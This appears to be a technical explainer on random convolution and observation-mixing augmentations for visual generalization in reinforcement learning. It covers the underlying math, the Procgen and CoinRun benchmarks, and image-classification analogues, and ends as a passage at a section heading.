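# Random convolutions and observation mixing for generalization in reinforcement learning

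## Why agents trained on a few levels fail on new ones

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. In video games and robot control, the agent often works from images alone. Such agents can master the scenes they trained on and then do badly on new scenes where the task is the same.

Two remedies change the images but not the game or simulator, and they require little extra computation. Random convolution passes each frame through a small image filter with fresh random weights. Network randomization trains an agent on images filtered this way. Observation mixing blends frames from different scenes, along with the numbers the agent learns to predict from them. *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2020) introduced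 the best-known version, mixreg. Both remedies aim to give an agent trained on a few scenes the benefit of training on more.

### The basic vocabulary

In a platform game, the underlying state at each step consists of the positions and speeds of the character, the enemies and the platforms. The agent sees only an observation, which is the image the game renders from that state. Its policy turns each observation into a probability for each possible action.

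After each action, the game moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1, which gives R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state. If a state has a value of 6 and jumping leads to an expected return of 7, jumping has an advantage of 1.

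Most of the game experiments in this area use proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between playing with the current policy and updating the network on the recorded play. For each recorded action *a* and observation *s*, it computes a probability ratio, r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s), and multiplies it by the estimated advantage A. Increasing this product makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. To keep one batch of play from changing the policy too much, PPO also computes the product with r clipped to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and uses the smaller of the two. *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) sets ε to 0.2. With that setting, if the probability of an action with a positive advantage rises from 0.20 to 0.30, the ratio is 1.5 but PPO counts it as 1.2, so raising the probability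 further brings no gain. The full objective also penalizes errors in the predicted value and adds a small bonus for keeping the policy random enough to explore.

In Q-learning, the network learns Q(s, a), the return to expect after taking action *a* on seeing *s*, and the agent picks the action with the highest Q. Training reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a target, R + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted Q of the best action on the next observation s′. A separate set of network weights computes the Q in the target. Rainbow, the version that appears in game benchmarks, adds six extensions to this method.

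### Levels and the generalization gap

A level is one instance of a game or task. A seed (an integer given to the level generator) or some other configuration determines its layout and appearance. In the formal problem, the experimenter draws n levels from a distribution, trains the agent on them, freezes the policy, and measures its average return on levels from the whole distribution. This evaluation is zero-shot, which *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines strictly as allowing neither further training on the test levels nor any data from them.

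The generalization gap is the average score on the training levels minus the average score on unseen levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured it in CoinRun, a platform game they built for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. The character starts at the far left and is rewarded only for collecting a single coin at the far right, past obstacles that kill on contact. The researchers trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on training sets of different sizes, with five runs for each size.

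| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 2,000 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |

The scores in the training column barely change with the number of levels, so they can't show on their own that 100 levels are too few. The network also affects generalization. A smaller, older design trained on 500 levels scored 97.9 in training and only 70.5 on unseen levels.

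The gap can be misleading on its own. An agent that presses buttons at random scores equally badly on training and test levels, so its gap is about zero. A method can also shrink the gap simply by doing worse in training. Kirk and colleagues recommend judging methods first by their test score and using the gap as a supplement, for instance to separate two methods that test about equally well.

### Appearance, layout and dynamics

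An unseen level can differ from the training levels in three ways, which Wang and colleagues call visual, structural and dynamical changes. A remedy for one may not help with another. Kirk and colleagues give a driving example that illustrates all three. Different weather or light changes how the same street looks, which is a visual change. A different city puts the car in new situations, which is a structural change and corresponds to a new layout in a game. A different road surface changes what happens when the car brakes, which is a dynamical change.

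*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) formalizes the case where only the appearance changes between levels. The states, rewards and dynamics stay fixed, and a level parameter θ affects only the observation, which is h(f(s), g_θ(s)) in state s. The function f draws the things that matter, such as the character and the monsters, the same way on every level. The function g_θ draws the scenery, which changes from level to level, and h combines the two into one image. An ideal policy uses only the output of f, so its score doesn't depend on θ. On a single level, though, many different policies can earn the full reward, and some of them use the output of g_θ.

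In *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) argue that all levels of a game belong to the same decision problem, since the rules never change, and that a new level merely shows the agent a part of the state space it hasn't visited. On that view, a new layout is an ordinary gap in experience. It still differs from a new background, which only changes how a known situation looks, because a new layout contains situations that no training frame shows.

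### How a background comes to stand in for progress

Song and colleagues found an example in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a side-scrolling platform game. They trained agents on 47 levels and rewarded them for moving forward. Saliency maps, which show the parts of the image that most influence the agent, highlighted the timer in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. This happened because the scenery slides backward as the character runs forward, so on a familiar level a cloud's position is a decent measure of the character's progress, and the timer is an even better one.

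Two experiments support the claim about the timer. An agent that saw only the scoreboard reached the same training reward, 5,000, as one that saw the whole screen. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, scores on 11 unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, while the spread between runs was about 40. They did not run the same test on the clouds, so the only evidence there is the saliency maps.

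Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute much of an agent's reliance on scenery to the value prediction. They compare two levels of Ninja, another platform game, whose opening frames show the same situation on a black background and a blue one. The correct move in both is to go right. But a trained agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50, and the reward of 10 comes only at the end. With a discount of 0.999 per step, a common setting for these games, the opening frame is worth about 9.76 on the black level and 9.51 on the blue. Since the situation is the same, the network has to recognize which level it is in to predict both values correctly, and it can do so from the background colour. The policy and the value usually share most of one network, so the policy ends up using features that identify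 training levels.

Their measurements fit this account. Across six training sets of 200 to 10,000 levels of the games Plunder and Maze, the agents that did better on unseen levels were worse at predicting value. This is only a correlation, and more levels would make value harder to predict anyway. They got stronger evidence by using a separate network to predict value and having the policy network predict advantages instead. Averaged over 16 games, this raised the score to 162% of plain PPO's on unseen levels and 131% on training levels.

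### The test beds

Most of the game results come from Procgen, a suite of 16 games, CoinRun among them, that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. Every game gives the agent a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and a choice of 15 actions, and every game can generate a practically endless supply of levels. There are two standard protocols:

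- **Hard:** 500 training levels and 200 million steps, about 24 hours on one graphics processor per game.
- **Easy:** 200 training levels and 25 million steps, about 3 hours.

Both the easy and hard protocols test agents on the full distribution of levels. Wang and colleagues tested mixreg on the hard protocol, while Raileanu and colleagues ran their comparison of methods on the easy one, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

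The gap between training and test scores varies a lot from game to game. In Raileanu and colleagues' results on the easy protocol, plain PPO scores 29.1 on training levels and 26.7 on unseen levels of FruitBot, but 7.1 and 2.4 on Heist. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that, on the hard setting, closing the gap with real levels alone can take as many as 10,000 of them. They also trained agents on one fixed sequence of levels, roughly the way older Atari benchmarks work. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels, but their performance on random sequences showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

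In Procgen, the same seed determines the background and the layout, so a new level usually changes both at once. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) notes that some of the games draw on a more diverse pool of backgrounds and objects than others, so the mix of changes also varies between games. A better test score on Procgen alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent got better at ignoring scenery or at handling new layouts.

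The DeepMind Control tasks involve controlling simulated bodies, such as a two-legged walker or a pole balanced on a cart. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation* (Hansen and Wang, 2020) turned them into a benchmark that tests generalization to new appearances while the physics stays the same. The agent trains in a single environment that always looks the same, then faces four kinds of test. Two randomize the colours of the background, the floor and the body, one mildly and one strongly. The other two play natural videos, one replacing only the sky and the other the entire background.

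Visual changes can sharply reduce an agent's return. On the walking task, an agent trained on randomly cropped frames earned an average return of 636 under mild colour changes, 400 under strong ones, 606 with video in the sky, and 56 with video across the whole background. Hansen and Wang suspect that their baseline agents rely on cues such as shadows, which correlate with reward in training but may be missing in the test. *VIGOR* (2026) tested several methods on these tasks under seven types of visual distraction, and returns still tended to fall for every method as the distractions got harder.

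### Changing the simulator or changing the picture

If agents fail because their training levels vary too little, the obvious remedy is to add variety. Domain randomization does this in the simulator by randomly changing textures, colours, lighting or camera position during training, and some versions also vary the physics. The hope is that the test conditions will fall within this wider range. Robotics researchers use the method to transfer policies from simulation to real robots.

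Hansen and Wang describe a trade-off in domain randomization. Too little leaves the test conditions outside the randomized range, but a lot makes learning slow or unstable, and finding the balance takes a good deal of engineering. On their robot-arm task, domain randomization lowered the return in the training environment from 14.5 to 9.3 and raised it under video backgrounds from 0.9 to 7.0. These figures are rough, since they come from five runs with standard deviations between 5 and 8, but both changes are in the expected direction.

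Data augmentation alters images after they are rendered, so it needs no access to the renderer. In the CoinRun experiments, Cobbe and colleagues covered parts of each frame with rectangles of random colour, a method they compare to domain randomization, and scores on unseen levels improved. Domain randomization itself requires a simulator that the researcher can control, as Raileanu and colleagues point out, and one isn't always available. The game may be a closed program, or the frames may come from a real camera. Data augmentation works in both cases and adds only a little computation to each training step.

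A filter applied to a finished frame changes both a wall and the enemy in front of it, because it has no information about which pixels belong to which object. A simulator has that information, so it can repaint the wall alone. The alteration must also keep the correct action the same, which many common image augmentations don't do. A mirrored photograph of a cat is still usable, but mirroring a frame of a platform game swaps left and right, so the recorded action now sends the character the wrong way.

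## What a random convolution does to an image

A convolution replaces each pixel of an image with a weighted sum of the pixels around it, using the same weights at every position. Neural networks normally learn these weights in training. In a random convolution, the weights are random and frequently redrawn instead of trained. *Network Randomization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2019) places such a layer between the game and the agent and redraws its weights at every training iteration. The layer changes the appearance of objects in the image but not their positions.

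### The weights and their scale

The kernel is the window of pixels that each weighted sum covers, and in this case it measures 3 by 3. A colour image has three channels (red, green and blue), so the window holds 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 numbers. Each of the three output channels has its own 27 weights, which makes 81 in all. Output channel c at row i and column j is

y_c(i, j) = Σ w_c,d(u, v) · x_d(i + u, j + v),

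where the sum runs over the three input channels d and over the offsets u and v from −1 to 1. Padding makes up for the pixels lost at the border, so the output has the same size as the input and the agent's own network needs no change. A frame of 64 by 64 pixels takes 81 × 4,096 multiplications, or about 332,000.

Lee and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and set its variance by the Xavier rule, a standard recipe for the starting weights of a neural network. The variance is 2 / (n_in + n_out), where n_in is the number of inputs that feed one output and n_out is the number of outputs that one input feeds. Both are 27 here, because the filter is 3 × 3 with three input channels and three output channels. The variance is therefore 1/27, and the standard deviation is about 0.19.

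With this variance, the output is on average as strong as the input. The weights are independent and have mean zero, so the cross terms drop out of the expected square of an output value:

E[y²] = (1/27) · (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₂₇²).

The right-hand side is the mean square of the 27 values in the window. The equality holds on average over many draws, but a single draw can make the image stronger or weaker.

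The printed formula is probably shorthand, but it could mislead someone who reimplements the method. It gives the spread as √(2 / (n_in + n_out)) and defines n_in and n_out as the numbers of channels, which are both 3. Taken literally as a standard deviation, this gives a variance of 1/3 instead of 1/27. The convolution would then multiply each frame's mean square by nine and triple typical pixel values. The stated reason for choosing the distribution is that it maintains the variance of the input, which is true only if the count is 27 rather than 3.

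### A sky and two coins

The effect on colour is easiest to follow with a kernel of a single pixel, where each output pixel depends only on the input pixel at the same place. There are then nine weights, and the Xavier variance is 2/(3 + 3) = 1/3. Suppose one draw gives these weights:

- new red = 0.9 R + 0.8 G + 0.3 B
- new green = −0.6 R − 0.7 G − 0.2 B
- new blue = 0.3 R − 0.5 G − 0.4 B

For a gold coin with red 1.0, green 0.8 and blue 0.2, the new red is 0.90 + 0.64 + 0.06 = 1.60. The same arithmetic gives the rest of the table.

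| Object | Red, green, blue before | Red, green, blue after |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 | 1.14, −0.86, −0.58 |
| Gold coin | 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.60, −1.20, −0.18 |
| Silver coin | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.60, −1.20, −0.48 |

Some of the new values are negative or above 1. A neural network can take these values as input, but a screen can't display them, so published pictures of randomized frames show rescaled colours.

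A random convolution gives every pixel of a plain sky the same new colour, so the sky stays flat and the coins keep their outlines. Two objects of the same colour still match, wherever they are in the frame. Lee and colleagues point out that this would help in a puzzle where coloured keys open matching doors.

A random convolution changes the contrast between colours. One way to measure this contrast is the straight-line distance between two colours, which is the square root of the summed squared differences in their three channels.

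| Pair | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Sky and gold coin | 1.02 | 0.70 |
| Sky and silver coin | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Gold coin and silver coin | 0.63 | 0.30 |

With these weights, the silver coin stands out from the sky more than before, the gold coin stands out less, and the two coins are harder to tell apart. Another draw would give a different result. For any two colours, the draw multiplies the squared distance between them by a random factor with an average of 1 (a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom, divided by 3). The distance itself shrinks in 61% of draws, and in 90% of draws it ends up between 0.34 and 1.61 times its original size. Two different colours almost never become exactly equal, but a faint contrast can become too faint to be of much use.

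### Flat areas, edges and texture

The coin example also applies exactly to flat areas under a 3 by 3 kernel. All nine pixels in the window have the same colour, so only the sum of the nine weights for each pair of channels matters. That sum has a variance of 9 × 1/27 = 1/3, the same as a weight in the one-pixel kernel.

Suppose one row of a grey image has an edge where the brightness steps from p to q, and the kernel has three weights a, b and c. Away from the edge, the output is (a + b + c)p on one side and (a + b + c)q on the other. Only the two pixels next to the edge mix both values, becoming (a + b)p + cq and ap + (b + c)q. The edge stays where it was, though it may gain a bright or dark fringe two pixels wide.

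Texture is less stable. If the row alternates between p + t and p − t, as in fine stripes, the output has an average brightness of (a + b + c)p and stripes of strength (b − a − c)t. These are different combinations of the weights, so one can be large while the other is small. Weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 keep 90% of the brightness and reduce the stripes to a tenth. Weights of 0.3, −0.5 and 0.4 reduce the brightness to a fifth and make the stripes 20% stronger. The pattern on a brick wall can therefore almost vanish in one draw and dominate in the next, while the wall's position and outline stay the same.

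The convolution thus preserves position, outline and the match between equal colours, but changes hue, brightness and fine texture with each draw. An agent that has to earn reward across many draws can't rely on a particular shade of blue to recognize a level, or on the coin's particular yellow.

### How large the kernel should be

A one-pixel kernel changes only colours. Larger kernels also change texture, and the larger they are, the coarser the patterns they can alter or create. But they also mix small objects with their surroundings. A small item in a 64-pixel game frame might be a solid square about 6 pixels wide. A 3 by 3 window fits entirely inside it at 16 of its 36 pixels, so those 16 all come out the same colour. A 7 by 7 window doesn't fit inside it anywhere, so every output pixel blends the object with its surroundings. In a photograph where the object is 100 pixels wide, the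 same window fits at 88% of the object's pixels and does little harm.

Choi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization*, saw this difference in image classification. As they enlarged the kernel, accuracy on unfamiliar images fell sharply for digits 32 pixels wide but not for pictures 224 pixels wide. Accuracy fell less when the kernel's weights faded towards its edge. This supports the view that including distant pixels in each sum causes the damage.

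### RandConv in image classification

Image classifiers have a problem similar to the agent's. A classifier trained on one kind of picture, such as photographs, often fails on another, such as sketches, even when the objects are the same. Researchers call each kind of picture a domain, and they call training on one domain to do well on others single domain generalization. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (Xu et al., 2020) introduced an augmentation called RandConv for this purpose.

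RandConv draws new weights for each small batch of training images. It also draws the kernel width k from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels, so some batches change only in colour and others also change in coarse texture. The weights have variance 1/(3k²), which for k = 3 is the same 1/27 as before. RandConv can also blend the result with the original image in a random proportion, which reduces the effect of the more extreme draws.

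The RandConv paper argues that the operation approximately preserves shape. Neighbouring pixels with similar texture form simple shapes, which make up the parts of an object. The layer randomly projects each image patch, a list of 3k² numbers, onto three numbers. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so similar patches stay similar, different patches usually stay different, and the boundary between them remains visible. With only three output numbers, the approximation is loose. In the coin example, the distance between two colours varied between 0.34 and 1.61 times its original size in 90% of draws. With 100 output channels, the range would narrow to between 0.88 and 1.12.

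The best-known test uses handwritten digits. Choi and colleagues trained a small network on 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of white digits on black, and tested it on four other collections. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, MNIST-M puts MNIST digits on colourful backgrounds, SYN contains computer-generated digits, and USPS contains digits from scanned mail. The table shows the percentage of digits classified correctly, and its last column is for their own method, a later variant of RandConv.

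| Test images | No augmentation | RandConv | Progressive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 32.52 | 61.66 | 69.67 |
| MNIST-M | 54.92 | 84.53 | 82.30 |
| SYN | 42.34 | 67.87 | 79.77 |
| USPS | 78.21 | 85.31 | 93.67 |
| Average | 52.00 | 74.84 | 81.35 |

These results are several years old and the network is tiny by current standards, so they are useful mainly for comparing the augmentations with each other. RandConv improves average accuracy by almost 23 points. This is as good as PDEN, which trains a series of networks to generate new styles and reaches 74.77%. RandConv also trains faster than PDEN, taking 13.0 milliseconds per step against 31.8. A step with no augmentation takes 3.3 milliseconds. Most of RandConv's extra time goes into a consistency loss, which trains the network to produce the same output for differently altered copies of an image. Without this loss, a step takes 4.7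 milliseconds and accuracy falls only to 73.74%.

On richer images the benefit is smaller and less even. PACS is a set of 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four domains: art, cartoons, photographs and sketches. When a standard network, ResNet-18, was trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, RandConv raised its average accuracy from 81.45% to 82.43%. All of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 68.40% to 77.88%. On art, cartoons and photographs it fell by between 1.4 and 2.2 points. Sketches have hardly any colour or surface texture, so a network that has learned to do without both has an advantage on them. In the other domains, colour and texture help to identify the object, so a network that ignores them loses some useful information.

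The usual explanation for the gains is that convolutional networks rely too heavily on texture and that random textures reduce this reliance. Lee and colleagues also give this explanation and support it with a small experiment on photographs of dogs and cats. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture (2025)* disputes that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely too heavily on texture. If the objection is right, the accuracy figures remain valid but may have another explanation, such as a reliance on colour.

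### Repeating a small kernel

To get more variety without the damage that large kernels do, Choi and colleagues applied a 3 by 3 convolution several times in a row, drawing the number of passes at random from 1 to 10. Each pass makes the area that can affect an output pixel two pixels wider, so after ten passes it is 21 pixels across. Pixels near the centre of this area still have the most influence, because far more paths through the layers connect them to the output than connect the pixels at the edge.

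Accuracy was higher when every pass used the same weights than when each pass used new ones. On the digits, repeated weights averaged 78.26%, while new weights averaged 74.72%, slightly below plain RandConv. On PACS, when the network trained on a single domain, repeated weights gave 68.39%, plain RandConv 67.50% and new weights 66.47%. The proposed explanation is that repetition gradually strengthens a single effect, whereas mixing different effects soon distorts the object.

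The full version, Pro-RandConv, adds two more random changes to each pass. The first shifts the positions where the kernel samples pixels by small random amounts, which slightly warps the image. The second changes the contrast by standardizing each channel's mean and spread, scaling and shifting the values at random, and compressing the result into the range from −1 to 1. With these additions, the averages rose to 81.35% on the digits and 68.88% on PACS.

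Pro-RandConv does best on SVHN, SYN and USPS, where the digits have different shapes from those in MNIST. The simpler RandConv is 2 points better on MNIST-M, which keeps the MNIST shapes and changes only the colours and backgrounds. Of the four datasets, MNIST-M is the closest to a pure appearance shift, where the same states look different at test time. In tests on three datasets of ordinary objects with three network sizes, Pro-RandConv beat RandConv every time after training on one domain, by 0.3 to 3.9 points. These results give little reason to prefer Pro-RandConv for an agent whose test levels differ from its training levels only in colour and scenery.

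### Recent versions and a rival approach

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Split-and-Combine* that both RandConv and its progressive version tend to produce images dominated by one colour. The coin example has the same flaw, since the sky and both coins came out strongly positive in red and negative in green. A random mix of three channels usually stretches some colour differences much more than others, and repetition compounds this. If each pass multiplies one colour difference by 1.5 and another by 0.8, then after ten passes the first is about 58 times its original size and the second is about a tenth. Pro-RandConv rescales the channels after every pass, which keeps the values in bounds but doesn't restore the lost differences.

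Their remedy cuts the image into a grid, gives each cell its own random style, and then runs random convolutions over the reassembled image to smooth the seams. The first step uses a processed version of the image, and the second uses the image itself. After the first pass, the method measures how uncertain the classifier is and continues only while that uncertainty stays below a threshold, for at most ten passes, so that the distortion stops before the object becomes unrecognizable. This test requires a classifier with a known set of labels. For an agent, the nearest equivalent would be the uncertainty of its policy, which can be high simply because several actions are equally good.

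Random convolutions suit medical imaging particularly well because different types of scan, such as CT and MR, show the same heart anatomy in different shades of grey. *Augmentation-based Domain Generalization and Joint Training from Multiple Source Domains (2025)* trains a system to outline the parts of the heart, using scans altered by a few random layers. Each altered scan is blended with the original, then rescaled so that the sum of its squared values equals that of the original. The Xavier rule preserves this sum only on average over random draws, not for every scan.

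*Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization (2025)* goes further by applying different random convolutions to different labelled regions of a scan. Each consists of four layers with kernels of width 1 or 3. In the journal version, *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching (2026)*, the complete method performs as well as a system trained on the target type of scan in several settings. Source matching, the other half of the method, may explain part of this result, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the convolutions. Treating regions separately removes the main limitation of a uniform filter, since an organ's shade can change without changing the shade of the tissue around it. It also requires a label for every point in the training scans. Medical segmentation data includes such labels by definition, but they are usually missing from the game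 frames an agent learns from.

A rival approach uses a text-to-image model to generate new training images from scratch. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization*, argue that augmentation can't produce every style that differs greatly from the training images. Their method learns one prompt for each category of object, then a growing collection of style prompts, each trained to differ from the earlier ones. The resulting images can vary much more than filtered copies, and the method outperforms earlier methods on standard classification benchmarks. It would be harder to use for an agent, because a generated game frame has to keep every platform and enemy in place for the recorded action to stay correct.

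## Training an agent behind a random layer

In network randomization, the agent both acts and learns on frames altered by a random convolution. Lee and colleagues add a feature matching loss, which penalizes the distance between the agent's internal features for a clean frame and for its altered copy. At test time, the agent averages its decisions over ten random layers. Later papers call the method Rand-FM.

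### One training iteration

The random layer has weights φ, and the agent's own network has weights θ. Training changes only θ. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw φ. With probability 0.1, use an identity kernel, which leaves every frame clean. Otherwise, draw random weights.
2. Play for 256 steps in several copies of the game at once. At each step, the layer transforms the frame, and the agent picks its action from the transformed frame.
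3. Estimate the advantage of each action.
4. Update θ on the recorded frames, passing them through the same layer.
5. Discard φ and start again.

The game experiments run 32 copies of the game and record 256 frames from each, so an iteration produces 8,192 frames. PPO goes through these frames three times, in eight small batches each time, which makes 24 updates of θ for each draw of φ. A run of 100 million steps uses about 12,200 draws, and about 1,200 of them leave the frames clean. Lee and colleagues include the clean draws because training on altered frames alone can make learning harder.

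All frames in an iteration pass through the same layer, so the colour scheme stays constant for 256 steps. Because a CoinRun episode can last 1,000 steps, the colours can change in the middle of a level.

Acting through the layer keeps PPO's arithmetic sound. The probability ratio becomes

r = π_new(a | f(s; φ)) / π_old(a | f(s; φ)),

where f(s; φ) is the transformed frame. Both probabilities refer to the same image, so the ratio equals 1 before the first update, as PPO requires. Raileanu and colleagues show that this can fail in methods that alter frames only after recording them.

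### The objective

Lee and colleagues write the loss for a simple policy gradient method as

L_policy = E[ −log π(a | f(s; φ); θ) · R ],

where R is the return from that step onwards. Minimizing it makes actions that led to high returns more likely. In the experiments, PPO's clipped objective does this job. The feature matching loss is

L_FM = E[ ‖h(f(s; φ); θ) − h(s; θ)‖² ],

and the total is

L = L_policy + 0.002 · L_FM.

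Here h is the output of the penultimate layer, a list of numbers from which the last layer computes the action probabilities. If a frame and its altered copy produce the same h, the agent assigns them the same action probabilities. Suppose h has two numbers, (2, 1) for the clean frame and (1, 3) for the copy. The squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5, which adds 0.01 to the loss.

If the feature matching loss were the only term, the agent could minimize it by giving every frame the same features. The policy term prevents this, because an agent with such features couldn't tell a pit from a platform. In clean iterations the two frames are identical, so the feature matching loss is zero. In the other iterations, computing this loss requires a second pass through the agent's network for the clean copy.

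### Averaging over ten layers at test time

Training defines the policy as an average over random layers, so acting through a single layer would leave the result partly to luck. At test time, Lee and colleagues draw M = 10 layers for every frame, compute the action probabilities behind each one, and average them:

π(a | s) ≈ (1/M) · Σ π(a | f(s; φ_m); θ).

If the agent gives jumping a probability of 0.9 on nine of the ten frames and 0.1 on the other because of an unlucky draw, the average is 0.82. The layers come from the same distribution as in training, so on average one of the ten leaves the frame unchanged. Each decision takes ten passes through the network instead of one.

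Lee and colleagues varied M and evaluated the agent 50 times at each setting. A larger M raised the average success rate and reduced its spread, but the benefit levelled off at about ten. This is because the random error in an average of M independent draws shrinks with the square root of M. Averaging ten draws cuts it to 32% of the error with one draw, and halving it from there would take 40 draws.

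Image classifiers often use the same trick, known as test-time augmentation. Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Greedy Policy Search* that the best augmentation for training isn't necessarily the best for averaging, and that plain crops and flips can beat more sophisticated choices. The random layer may therefore be more useful in training than at test time. When Wang and colleagues later ran network randomization on Procgen, they skipped the averaging, so their scores may slightly understate the method's performance.

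The agent still has to choose an action, either by sampling from the averaged probabilities or by taking the most probable action. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) describes a policy that scored 5.1 times as much as random play on unseen levels when it sampled, but less than random play when it always took its most probable action. Nine of the eleven codebases in that study sample, but their evaluation code doesn't make this choice explicit. The choice matters more with averaging, because the average spreads the probability over more actions when the ten altered frames lead to different decisions.

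### Dogs, cats and a misleading colour

Lee and colleagues first tested the idea on classifying photographs of dogs and cats, which they split by the animal's colour. The training set contains 10,047 images of bright dogs and dark cats, and the test set contains 5,738 images of dark dogs and bright cats. A classifier that uses only colour would get every training image right and every test image wrong.

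They trained ResNet-18 from scratch so that pretraining on other photographs could not affect the results. The table shows accuracy, in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 95.0 | 40.3 |
| Cutout (random coloured boxes) | 95.9 | 41.2 |
| Colour jitter | 95.2 | 43.5 |
| Inversion | 91.0 | 47.1 |
| Greyscale | 96.4 | 70.9 |
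| Network randomization | 95.9 | 84.4 |

Without augmentation, the classifier does worse than chance, but its accuracy is well above 0%, so it also learned something about shape.

The differences between the augmentations can mostly be explained by how each one changes hue and brightness. Colour jitter multiplies brightness, contrast and saturation by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. It can make a bright dog dimmer, but it doesn't swap bright and dark. Greyscale removes hue and keeps brightness, so its large gain suggests that much of the misleading signal was in the hue. A random convolution disrupts both hue and brightness. It multiplies a grey area by the sum of its random weights, which is as likely to be negative as positive, so in about half of all draws a bright dog on a darker background comes out darker than the background.

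Inversion also swaps bright and dark, by turning half of the images into negatives, but it barely helps. A network may be able to recognize a negative and correct for it. The three inversion runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.1 points, compared with 4.5 for network randomization.

Lee and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size on a validation set of 1,000 images, which also contained dark dogs and bright cats. Someone with a real biased dataset wouldn't have such a set, so the absolute scores are probably a little too high. The comparison between methods is still reasonable.

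The colour-sorted photographs come from *Learning Not to Learn* (2018), which removes a known bias by using labels that mark each image as bright or dark. Lee and colleagues report 90.3% for that method, which also started from a pretrained network. This score may not be comparable with their 84.4%, because *Learning Not to Learn* describes a test set with no colour bias, which is easier than one with the bias reversed.

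When every dog in the training data is bright and every cat is dark, the data cannot show whether colour or shape defines the classes. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) uses eleven versions of the training set, with the share of dark dogs rising from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points, and notes that colour and label are indistinguishable at both ends. A random layer favours shape by making colour unreliable. This reflects the experimenter's assumption that colour is irrelevant, which would be wrong in some tasks. Lee and colleagues tested a case where colour does matter, using agents and gold and silver coins.

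### CoinRun with one level

The simplest agent experiment used a single CoinRun level with a fixed layout, two moving obstacles and a blue desert in the background. Agents trained on it for 100 million steps. The test kept the layout and replaced the desert with one of 26 other backgrounds, including grassland, the seabed and outer space. Only the appearance changed, so even an agent that had memorized the level could finish it if it recognized where it was.

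The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the agent collected the coin, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Method | Training background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 34.6 ± 4.5 |
| Greyscale | 100 | 26.9 ± 13.1 |
| Inversion | 95.0 | 37.5 ± 0.8 |
| Cutout | 100 | 41.9 ± 5.5 |
| Colour jitter | 100 | 43.1 ± 1.4 |
| Random layer | 95.0 | 76.7 ± 1.3 |
| Random layer and feature matching | 100 | 78.1 ± 3.5 |

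Three general remedies for overfitting (dropout, L2 regularization and batch normalization) scored between 25.3% and 34.1% on new backgrounds, no better than plain PPO. Greyscale did well on the dogs and cats but seems to hurt here. It removes differences in hue between backgrounds but not differences in pattern or brightness.

Three runs are few, but the random layer's lead over every other method is more than 30 points, far larger than the spread between runs. Feature matching added only 1.4 points on new backgrounds, with a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the experiment gives no good evidence that it helps there. It may help on the training background, where the success rate rose from 95% to 100%, but the runs without it had a standard deviation of 7.1 points.

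The random layer also interferes with information the agent could use. In these experiments, two coloured boxes in the top left corner of each frame show the character's horizontal and vertical speed. The layer recolours the boxes each time its weights are redrawn, so a given colour no longer stands for a given speed. The agent still achieved a perfect score on this one level.

*VIGOR* gives more credit to consistency between internal features. Its agent learns a model of the environment and, by default, trains on frames blended with unrelated photographs. The researchers replaced this blending with random convolution, and then with a filter that removes bands of spatial frequencies from the image. The agent generalized well in all three cases, and they conclude that consistency is the source of its robustness. But all three versions kept the consistency requirement, so the experiment shows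 that several strong augmentations work about equally well in that system, but not how well they would work without the requirement. When Lee and colleagues kept the augmentation and removed the feature matching loss, performance fell very little.

Some recent work uses random convolution as one of several augmentations. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) randomly chooses either random convolution or blending with photographs of scenes for each batch.

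### CoinRun with 500 levels

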